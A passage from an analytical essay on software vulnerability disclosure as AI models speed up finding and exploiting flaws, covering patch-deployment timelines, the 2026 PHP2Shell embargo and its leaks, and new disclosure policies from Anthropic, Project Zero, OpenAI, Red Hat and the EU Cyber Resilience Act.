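Large vendors have kept to roughly their old pace. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws from independent researchers to vendors, gives them 120 days to release a patch. In a sample of 1,417 cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers are faster. In 2026 they fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days. The median was 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

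Maintainers who receive reports in bulk have fixed only a small share of the flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4 percent had a fix.

Lbath and colleagues give a higher figure for the same month. They found fixes for 464 of 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 165 of 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly, or 12 percent of all 5,087. The other count covers almost the same number of reports, 5,083, so the two probably differ on what counts as fixed. VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVE records by 9 November. Maintainers usually publish a record together with the fix, which suggests that the lower count of 217 fixes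 is too low.

Even the higher figure leaves almost 4,500 flaws without a fix. Some of the reports were new in November, and others may concern minor problems that maintainers could reasonably leave until later. Low repair rates for bulk reports also predate language models. Syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, sent 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26 percent of them within 90 days. Google's Big Sleep agent sends far fewer reports, but 82 of its 87 have led to fixes. Lbath and colleagues caution that these programmes differ in the software they test and the severity of the flaws they find, so how reports are sent may not explain the whole gap.

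Until maintainers fix the remaining flaws in Anthropic's ledger, silence about them only postpones any harm.

### How long users take

Once a patch exists, the risk depends on how many machines have it by the time attackers have an exploit. Lbath and colleagues cite two measurements of how quickly patches spread. Among 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half, while manual updates took 41 days. In businesses, a patch for programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of the machines.

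These figures can be used in the earlier model, in which the share of unpatched machines falls exponentially. In that model, the share of machines patched by the end of a delay equals the share of total exposure that the delay prevents.

| Measured speed | Mean patching time | Patched after 14 days | Patched after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in 27 days (silent updates) | 39 days | 30% | 1.3% |
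| Half in 41 days (manual updates) | 59 days | 21% | 0.8% |
| 90 percent in six months (businesses) | 79 days | 16% | 0.6% |

Defenders use a two-week delay to patch, but most haven't finished patching when it ends. If attackers need only 12 hours, as the fastest experiments suggest for some flaws, about one machine in a hundred has the patch in time. Administrators may patch much faster when a flaw makes the news.

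Organisations often leave vulnerabilities unrepaired even when they know that attackers are active. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully repaired only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Those organisations already had a warning, so more published detail would probably have made little difference to many of them.

### Where the time goes

Several people usually handle a patch before it reaches a machine. The maintainer has to reproduce the fault, find its cause and write a change that doesn't break anything else. Many users run old versions, so the maintainer may have to write the fix several times. The fix then waits for a release date. In open-source projects it may already be public by then, as the Firefox fixes in the Anthropic experiment were.

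The packagers, who build other people's software into their own products, act next. They include the two companies that shipped the imaginary archive library and phone manufacturers that adapt Google's Android system. Each has to notice the fix, merge it with its own changes and test the result. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* analysed 567,000 update records for 904 devices from six manufacturers and found that timing differed notably between manufacturers, device types and regions. Two people with the same flaw in their phones may therefore get the fix at different times, while an attacker can start work as soon as the first version of the fix is public.

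Packagers have good reason to test updates. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which software projects accepted 65 percent of automatic security updates to the libraries they used, and 3 percent of the updates broke the build. A 3 percent failure rate is tolerable for one library, but a product that takes in 50 updates has about a 78 percent chance of at least one failure if the failures are independent.

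Users add the last delay because they can't always install a patch immediately. A hospital or factory may be unable to restart a system during working hours, and some organisations don't know which systems they own. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) singles out the devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet. These devices often have to run without interruption, may be missing from the inventory, and can't run the usual monitoring software. The report recommends staggered patching schedules, which limit the damage from a bad patch but leave some devices exposed for longer.

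The same period of withholding details applies to all these stages. If a finder's 30-day delay starts when the maintainer releases a patch, it could end before a packager has released its own version.

### What defenders need the details for

As Culp argued in 2001, defenders can install a patch without understanding the flaw, but much of their work before and after patching requires knowledge of it.

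One such task is writing detection rules, which tell monitoring software what an attack looks like. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), a member of VulnCheck's research team explains that the team writes exploits, runs them against its own test systems, uses them to create detections and then tries to evade those detections. With only a description, the team would have to guess which traffic to look for. Detection rules matter most to users who can't patch yet, the same users that withholding details is meant to protect.

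Administrators also need details to find out whether their systems are exposed. A CVE record may name a product that runs on 400 of a company's servers, while the flaw affects only the 12 with an old feature switched on. An administrator who knows this can repair or disconnect those 12 the same evening. Otherwise, the administrator has to treat all 400 as urgent or, more likely, leave them for monthly maintenance.

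After a zero-day attack, users need to know whether an intruder is already in their systems. When Citrix patched two exploited flaws in its NetScaler network products in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant advised customers to check for signs of a break-in before patching, because the patch might not remove the attacker. Customers can do that only if someone tells them what signs to look for.

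Outsiders also need details to check the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7 percent failed to remove the flaw completely. The Android study cites Google's report that half of the zero-days found in attacks in 2022 were variations of flaws that vendors had already patched. Other researchers might have caught some of these sooner with a full account of the original flaw, but that account would also have shown attackers where to look.

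Defenders can use AI to reconstruct withheld details too, but doing so for many flaws is expensive. Anthropic's Windows experiment cost roughly $2,000 per exploit. At that rate, rebuilding exploits for the 350 flaws that Google rated high-risk in August alone would cost about $700,000. A large security firm could afford that and spread the cost over its customers, but a school or a small clinic could not. Attackers need only one working exploit, so they can pick the flaw that is cheapest to exploit.

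Free proofs of concept from the internet are unreliable substitutes for withheld ones. Peterson reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August 2026, and that fake exploits written by AI are now common for prominent flaws. VulnCheck most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit code. When a finder delays releasing a genuine proof of concept, defenders may spend that time testing fakes.

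Most users never write their own detection rules, so withholding details from the public harms them less if the firms that protect them have those details. In the OpenEMR case, VulnCheck had issued many of the CVE records itself, and Baines writes that its exploit team provided coverage immediately, before the first attacks on the decoys. But clinics that hadn't bought such a service had to rely on public information.

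## The PHP embargo of 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate that PHP runs about 70 percent of the websites whose server language outsiders can identify. Two flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Starting in August 2026, PHP's maintainers kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while they wrote a patch and prepared other companies to distribute it. The case tests all four premises of the argument for withholding because several firms found the flaws, outsiders tried to reconstruct them from leaks, about a hundred companies used the delay, and the secrecy had drawbacks.

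### A fix that stalled in 2024

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first external audit in years. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget limited how much of the code the audit could cover. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab found, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the two PHP2Shell flaws.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays several of the language's developers, explained the delay on the day of the patch in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The developers suspected an attack might be possible but found no way to carry one out. They drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't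 agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

Schneier complained that secrecy lets maintainers leave flaws unfixed, and something similar happened here without any bad faith. The flaw was discovered internally, so no outside finder was waiting to publish. A 90-day deadline might have forced the team to choose a fix, although a finder who couldn't demonstrate an attack would have had little leverage. The two-year delay has no known victims, but the flaw was still there when much better tools for finding it arrived.

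### Ten weeks of preparation

The Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it says later reports revealed the full danger. These reports came after PHP joined Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. The security firm Calif began an audit under the programme on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August, with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. The security company Wiz reported further attack routes on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

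Two reports on the same day are less surprising given that Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme and may well have used the same models. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that another security firm, Trail of Bits, also found the flaws. With so many honest finders, the maintainers had little reason to assume that no attacker would find the flaws too. The earliest recorded attack attempt, however, dates from 17 October, 67 days after the first reports.

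Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, attributes the secrecy to how quickly AI models can now write exploits. The PHP Foundation gave the same reasoning in general terms on 19 August, eight days into the embargo. The Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers to keep details private until users can protect themselves, because "every attacker in the world" has the details once they are public.

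PHP needed an unusually large embargo because it publishes source code, while most users install versions that others have built from it. Volker Dusch, who works on AI security at the Foundation, described the preparations in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The fix had to pass through Linux distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, and through the companies that build on their versions. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team couldn't reach. Firewall vendors such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block attacks on sites that would be slow to patch. The team also helped adapt the fix for some versions that PHP no longer supports.

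Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said there were close to 100 vendors. Arithmetic supports CISA's warning about large embargoes. If each of 100 participants has a 1 percent chance of letting something slip, the chance that none does is only 37 percent.

### The leaks

PHP planned to publish on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' two CVE identifiers began circulating online. Poireault traces them to a post by the user petecooper on the forum Hacker News. Petecooper gave the planned date, said the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5, and warned that they could let attackers take over servers. On the ladder of detail, the post covers the flaws' existence and part of a description.

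The user later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, petecooper had not known about an embargo and wanted to warn people who update PHP only every four weeks. Other users were leaking information too.

Calif then made a more serious mistake when, according to Greig, it accidentally published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. The video revealed further details about the flaws. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes these copies sped up other people's attempts to write exploits.

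PHP had reserved the right to publish early if details became public or attackers began using the flaws. It brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. The Foundation argues that it couldn't have released the patch immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

One of those distributors, Chainguard, supplies software in ready-to-run packages called images. It published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the planned release. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the compiled fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

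### Whether anyone rebuilt the attack before the patch

Several people claimed on social media to have working exploits before the patch came out. The Foundation checked several that circulated on the evening of 20 October and found that none worked. Dusch told Barnes that several of those he examined worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. Fake exploits had caused the same confusion after React2Shell.

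Traps set by security companies provide more reliable evidence. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) both report traffic from before the patch. Amazon does too, according to Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's honeypots record the earliest known attempt |
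| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers begin to circulate |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive a request that resembles an exploit |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed images |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise records its first related activity, a scan |
| 21 October, 13:48 | The first CVE record appears, at about the same time as the patches |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker first succeeds against a GreyNoise sensor |

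None of the attempts before the patch shows that anyone had a working attack. OffSeq's decoys only imitate a server, so no exploit could have succeeded against them. Amazon doesn't know whether the early attempts it saw would have worked on a real system.

The attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October came three days before the public leaks, so the sender can't have been working from them. It came through a commercial anonymising service, and Amazon couldn't tell how the sender had learned of the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. It's also possible that someone inside the embargo was testing through the service, since the honeypot's records would look the same. Either of Whittaker's explanations would contradict the strict form of the first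 premise, but neither would mean that the secret had spread widely.

Attackers' slow progress after the release is the best reason to doubt that anyone rebuilt the attack from the leaks, because the public patch gave them far more to work with. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by late that evening. The first public evidence of success came only on 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of Perplexity had by then recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained the ability to run commands on honeypots. Karimi had set up those machines to make the attack easier. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts, two of which succeeded, both from the same address.

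Anyone working from the leaks had less than a day and only the identifiers, a range of versions and the video. They probably failed, but a capable group that succeeded would have had good reason to keep quiet. Skilled researchers could clearly build an exploit. Trail of Bits had a working one by 25 October, which it did not publish, and its chief executive, Dan Guido, described it as reliable on ordinary production servers. But Trail of Bits had been auditing PHP before the release, so its speed doesn't show how quickly an outsider could have built an exploit from the patch.

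Finding the flaw from a rumour was apparently much easier. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises an account by Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, the company found the same problem using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. Chainguard received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

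Lorenc had an interest in presenting the flaw as easy to find. An outsider would also have had to work out for themselves which of the model's findings were real and serious. But the account suggests that a capable team can find a flaw within hours using only an announcement that names the product.

### Chainguard's reasons

Chainguard didn't respond when Greig asked about the early release, but Lorenc explained it on LinkedIn soon afterwards. He apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress and gave three reasons for publishing: Chainguard had needed little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, much about the coming fixes was already public, and several security vendors had confirmed on the evening of 20 October that attackers were using exploits. Lorenc argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release in those circumstances. He added that Chainguard had made the fixed images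 available to everyone, not just its customers.

Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that the vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", with no confirmed exploit. Lorenc also says he informed the group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Both could be right if "the group" didn't include the PHP team, but neither has said exactly who learned what and when.

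Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that if probing is enough to end an embargo early, no embargo can last, because someone is always probing. Lorenc's other two reasons are harder to dismiss. A flaw that a model finds from a basic prompt is unlikely to stay secret for long after people learn where to look. But that is a reason to release the fix earlier for everyone. When one distributor publishes alone, its users get the fix, but attackers can study it before anyone else can patch.

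Six hours might have been enough for an attacker to use that advantage. In Anthropic's Windows experiment, Mythos Preview took only slightly longer to find most of the flaws, though it could exploit fewer than half of them. No public evidence suggests that anyone used Chainguard's images this way. GreyNoise saw its first scan 55 minutes after the images appeared, but the scanner's label contained one of the CVE identifiers, which had been public since the day before.

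### What the silence bought

Without the embargo, PHP would have had to publish either a flaw with no fix or a fix that most users couldn't yet install in the usual way. In the first case, every affected server would have stayed exposed until a patch arrived. In the second, attackers could have studied the source code while Debian, Red Hat and the others were still building their versions. The embargo let them do most of that work before the fix was public.

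Much of the ten weeks went into the fix. Chainguard was still helping to test it on 17 October, four days before the release. Dusch explained that the same mistake could appear in many places and that missing one would mean another release. The embargo lasted 71 days, longer than CERT/CC's standard 45 but within Project Zero's 90. A 45-day deadline would have expired on 25 September, more than three weeks before those tests.

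Whittaker concludes that the embargo largely held and that coordination probably prevented many break-ins, but also says that the flaws were hard to exploit. This makes it difficult to tell how much the embargo helped. Defiant, which makes the Wordfence firewall for WordPress sites, had blocked more than 74,000 attempts by 22 October and knew of no confirmed break-in among the more than 5 million sites it protects. Firewall rules may have stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or most of the attacks may have been going to fail anyway. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, both the preparation and the leaks would have mattered more.

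Some attackers eventually got in. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries, including on a network with ties to the US government. It can be difficult to confirm that an intruder used a particular flaw. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October but withdrew the claim two days later.

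The harm on the last day was mainly lost money, working time and service. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, some of them before the patch was available. Maintainers and distributors had to finish in one day the work they had planned for two. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had it.

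The secrecy partly caused that scramble, since ordinary operators couldn't prepare for a release they knew nothing about. After the leak made the flaws public, the European Union's emergency response team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready to patch. Those warnings gave attackers little useful information that wasn't already circulating. A planned notice might have given operators the same head start with less confusion, but Chainguard's experience suggests that even a bare warning about PHP would have sent attackers searching.

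### Servers without a patch

Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws within hours of the release, and Amazon argued that organisations should now measure their patching times in hours. Many PHP servers were unlikely to be patched that quickly. PHP2Shell affects versions as old as 5.4, but PHP issued regular releases only for version 8.2 and later. The fix for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 was available only as source code, which someone had to build and install.

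Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15 percent, ran versions that PHP no longer supports. Talos, Cisco's security group, estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. The estimates differ partly because VirusTotal's figure is a minimum count of addresses, and one address doesn't always correspond to one vulnerable system. Some owners of old versions could use the adapted fixes, and some systems will never get an available patch because nobody maintains them.

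VirusTotal also found only 85,000 addresses, less than 2 percent, running the newest releases available before the emergency. This probably understates how many were up to date, because distributors often add security fixes to older versions without changing the version number. But it suggests that many owners did not usually update promptly. The embargo could ensure that a patch was ready on 21 October, but owners still had to install it.

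### The fixes that followed

PHP handled its next problem differently. On 23 October it published an advisory about a related but less serious flaw before it had a patch, and told administrators to switch off one setting until the next regular release. The original advisory had already recommended the same change. Publishing early made sense because users could protect themselves immediately and, according to Dusch, an attack required very particular conditions.

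By 19 November PHP had released patches for seven more critical flaws that could let attackers run commands, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). One of the patches corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, so ten weeks of private work had not fully removed the original problem. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said the whole industry was spending its AI budgets on PHP2Shell in the week after the release. That attention may have helped expose the incomplete fix, and attackers could have been looking for it too. Administrators who had rushed to patch in October had to do so again four weeks later.

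## Disclosure rules and proposals since AI

In the four weeks after the PHP patch, OpenAI proposed a plan for handling critical flaws, Red Hat defended distributors' current process, and Google's Project Zero and Anthropic rewrote their deadlines. The rules differ partly because the organizations behind them doubt different premises of the argument for withholding details. Those who think attackers may already know the details want a shorter disclosure window, while those more worried about slow defenders want to warn more of them in advance.

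### Thirty days instead of ninety

For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise. Anthropic argues that its old 90-day window was based on two assumptions that no longer hold: that fixes moved at human speed and that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. Project Zero had announced its own change three days earlier. Under its new "Full X" policy, the team publishes the details X days after reporting a flaw, regardless of when the vendor patches it. X is currently 90 and, according to the policy, will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

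| Policy | Time for the vendor to patch | When details appear if the vendor patches in time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, old | 90 days | 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, 2021 | 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days, later 60, then 30 | At the deadline |

Both organisations still allow only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

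A shorter disclosure window is a response to doubts about the first premise, that no attacker already has the secret, but it does little good unless it makes maintainers work faster. If a maintainer needs 60 days regardless of the deadline, a 30-day limit gives every attacker the details for a month before users have a patch. Under a 90-day limit, users are in danger during those 60 days only if a hostile party finds the flaw independently. Even at a yearly rediscovery rate of 90 percent, the chance that anyone else finds it in 60 days is about 32 percent, and many of those finders would be honest. Duplicate discoveries tend to come early, which would raise that figure, but the 30-day limit is certain to expose users.

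Large vendors did speed up when Project Zero set deadlines, but volunteers may not be able to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found flaws in 680 open-source projects, and that maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of those flaws. Anthropic concedes that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to send a patch or workaround with each report where possible, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large batch of reports. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

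Anthropic had also let some of its old deadlines pass. In November, some high- and critical-severity reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and the company gave the maintainers another 30 days. Schneier argued that vendors act because they expect publication, so a deadline that the finder doesn't enforce puts much less pressure on them.

The new deadlines have exceptions for software that is hard to update and for flaws that need a change to a technical standard. They also don't apply to AI-found flaws that no human has reviewed. This last exception could be large, because Anthropic had sent 63 percent of the reports in its November ledger to maintainers without review by the outside firm. If none of those had human review, and the mix stays the same, the deadlines will cover only about 37 percent of what its models find.

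### Whether a patch gives the secret away

The two organisations disagree about the second premise, that outsiders can't work out the rest in useful time. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that Project Zero stopped withholding details for 30 days after a patch because attackers can now learn them from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch is released, and warns that withholding details can give users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic kept its waiting period but shortened it from 45 days to 30.

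Anthropic's own experiments support keeping some delay. Mythos Preview turned fewer than half of the Firefox patches into exploits, so withholding the details of the others would still have protected users from that model. If half of the affected machines get the patch within 27 days, as with silent automatic updates, and attackers can do nothing without the details, a 45-day delay prevents 68 percent of the exposure that follows the patch, and a 30-day delay prevents 54 percent. If attackers can reconstruct the flaw in an afternoon, either delay prevents almost none of that exposure.

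Project Zero's new rule will at first keep many details secret for longer. If a vendor patches on day 10, Project Zero will publish the details on day 90, rather than on day 40 as under the old rule. The new date is later for every patch that arrives before day 60. Once the limit falls to 60 days, the new date will be later only for patches before day 30, and with a 30-day limit it will never be later.

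Silvanovich's other reason fits the rule better. The team finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. With a fixed date, it doesn't have to decide whether a fix is complete or whether a vendor deserves extra time. The drawback is that users of slow vendors may get the patch and the published details on the same day, as they could under the 2020 rule. The team can still grant exceptions to prevent widespread harm, and has done so five times in 12 years.

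### Announcing that a report exists

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a notice soon after it reports a flaw. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial, and the 2026 policy keeps it. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but includes nothing about the flaw itself. Project Zero aims to publish it about a week after the report, though a Google spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* said this depends on time zones and publication reviews.

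The practice responds to the fourth premise, that silence does less harm than it prevents. A phone manufacturer that uses a supplier's software in its products can see that a fix may be on the way and ask about it. Customers can see which vendors have reports outstanding. Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the practice in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

Attackers can also learn from a notice where to search, and how much this helps them depends on the product. The first entries on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) included flaws in Windows and in the Dolby Unified Decoder, which turns compressed audio into sound. People already assume that Windows has undiscovered flaws, and searching all of it takes a lot of work. The decoder is much smaller, so an attacker with a capable model could search it thoroughly. Project Zero could reduce the risk by naming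 only the larger product that contains a small component, but then companies that use the component might not realise that the notice concerned them.

### Emergencies and ordinary bugs

Anand, the analyst who was eleventh to report the same flaw in an online store, wants vendors to drop other work and fix every critical flaw immediately. If a vendor can't do that within a week, Anand considers the delay the vendor's problem, not a reason for the finder to stay silent. This position follows naturally from doubting both of the first two premises. If other people know about the flaw before the patch and everyone can exploit it after, the vendor has no safe period to schedule the work.

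The number of serious flaws makes the advice hard to follow. Google rated 350 new flaws as high-risk in August 2026, more than eleven a day. No organisation can treat all of them as emergencies, and most will never be attacked. A rushed patch is also more likely to break something or leave part of the flaw in place, and even PHP's ten weeks of work produced an incomplete fix. The advice works better for a vendor that runs its own online service, such as Anand's store, because it can reverse a bad update within minutes and nobody else has to install anything.

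Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, explains that maintainers owed finders a prompt reply because finders offered insight into the code and silence until the fix, both of which were scarce. Now maintainers and attackers can both get that insight from a language model, so secrecy matters much less. Valsorda thinks the difficult work is deciding which of the many suspected flaws are real, and that a stranger's report helps with this about as little as a model's raw output. By then the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had announced that they would close their security reporting channel for a month. Valsorda at first thought this went too far but could no longer find a good argument against it.

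Valsorda is probably right about the flaws that popular models report on every run, but models don't find the same flaws for everyone. In the test on Mythos-linked bugs, the best of the other models found only two of six. A maintainer who ignored all outside reports would miss some flaws that their own model didn't find, and couldn't tell in advance which ones.

### Who hears first

OpenAI has had a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software since 2025, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already covered flaws found by AI agents. Its plan of October 2026 deals with a harder case, a flaw that reaches many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

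1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and write a fix, then use the strongest models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an old version, and a firewall company might write rules to block attacks.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix is settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
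5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

The plan relies heavily on the third premise, that defenders use the delay. Its criteria for choosing early participants are how many others they protect, how long they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. Each gets only what its work requires, so one company might receive a working exploit while another receives only the traces an attack leaves in logs. The maintainers have the final say. They would reconsider the date if attackers began using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch exposed it or if work on the fix stalled.

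Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's programme for coordinating flaws in other companies' products, writes in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the main weakness of such plans is that every finder is one more party to the embargo and raises the odds of a leak. A coordinator can decide how many distributors to tell but not how many people find the flaw. At the 1 percent risk per participant used in the PHP example, cutting the list from 100 to 20 raises the chance of keeping the secret from 37 to 82 percent, but the other 80 companies then start work on the same day as the attackers. Even a small leak can be enough, because "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," as Moussouris writes of how Chainguard found the PHP flaws.

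Governments can warn hospitals and power companies that no maintainer could reach, but some also run agencies that break into computers and could use an unpatched flaw. OpenAI has asked for advice on how long windows should be and how to balance early warning against the risk of leaks. It has also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch machines they manage but can no longer log into.

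Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux to businesses, defended the existing process five days after the PHP patch. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process driven by people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case at more length. Specialists still have to confirm a flaw, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix, advise operators and coordinate with people they trust.

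This describes well where the time goes, but it doesn't show that the secret will last that long. Trust doesn't restrain an attacker running a model, who never agreed to an embargo. Chainguard was a trusted distributor and still published early. Red Hat also benefits from embargoes, because they let its customers have a tested patch on the first day. But if an embargoed flaw leaks, Red Hat's own rules have it publish immediately so that customers know about the risk.

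### Keeping the fix out of sight

An open-source project can reveal a vulnerability before releasing the fix if its developers write the fix in public. The median Firefox patch in Anthropic's experiment was visible for 19 days before users could install it. If an attacker needs half a day to build an exploit from such a patch, every Firefox user is exposed for more than 18 days before they can install the fix. Closing the gap between patch and release would prevent more exposure than withholding details for two weeks after the release, which prevents at most 14 days of exposure and usually less.

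Anand points to a Linux kernel case in which even a short embargo failed. Around the end of April 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported two flaws to the kernel's security team and submitted fixes in public. On 7 May, Kim and the Linux distributors agreed on a five-day embargo. The same day, an unrelated party published details of an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then released everything, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft saw limited attacks within 24 hours. Nobody has established whether the other party had read Kim's public fixes or found the flaw independently.

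Projects can instead prepare fixes in a private copy of the code and publish the change, the finished update and the announcement together. Red Hat's embargoes already end this way. But fewer people review and test the fix before release, and open-source projects depend on strangers to notice mistakes. Maintainers also have to release the fix for all supported versions at the same time, because a fix published for one version reveals the flaw in the others.

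An older method is to write a fix that doesn't point to the flaw. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public. Moussouris recalls that the patches were written so that it took some skill to work out the flaw from them. The details came out after 13 days, when a security firm accidentally published a blog post. A disguised patch is much weaker protection against a model that can compare two versions of a program and test thousands of guesses, and it can also mislead honest reviewers.

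Firewall companies can also protect users before the announcement, which helps people who will patch late. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* recounts that its partners prepared such protections for PHP. A company that filters traffic on its own servers can keep its rules secret. If customers install the rules on their own equipment, anyone who obtains a copy can study what it blocks. Neither kind protects a server without such a firewall.

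### The Cyber Resilience Act

All these policies are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of disclosure a legal duty for manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, they must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national emergency response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

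The Act therefore applies where the first premise has already failed. It counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts don't meet that test, so the probes that Chainguard cited as a reason to publish early would not have triggered the Act's deadline. A private report from a finder doesn't meet it either, so the Act doesn't change ordinary disclosure windows.

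Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. One requires manufacturers to publish information about flaws they have fixed, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to patch. The Act does not set a number of days for this delay, so manufacturers will still have to judge how long a flaw's details stay secret after the patch is released.

In October 2023 a group of security experts objected to the draft in an open letter. They warned that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which could leak or tempt intelligence services. The final Act lets the national team delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances. AI makes the objection somewhat stronger, because a thief might now need only a brief description from such a list to build an attack. However, some attackers already know about these flaws, so a leak would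 only add to their number.

### Restricting the model

An AI company can control who uses the models that reconstruct flaws. Unlike disclosure rules, which control what people learn about one flaw at a time, this protects the second premise for every flaw at once, including those whose patches are already public.

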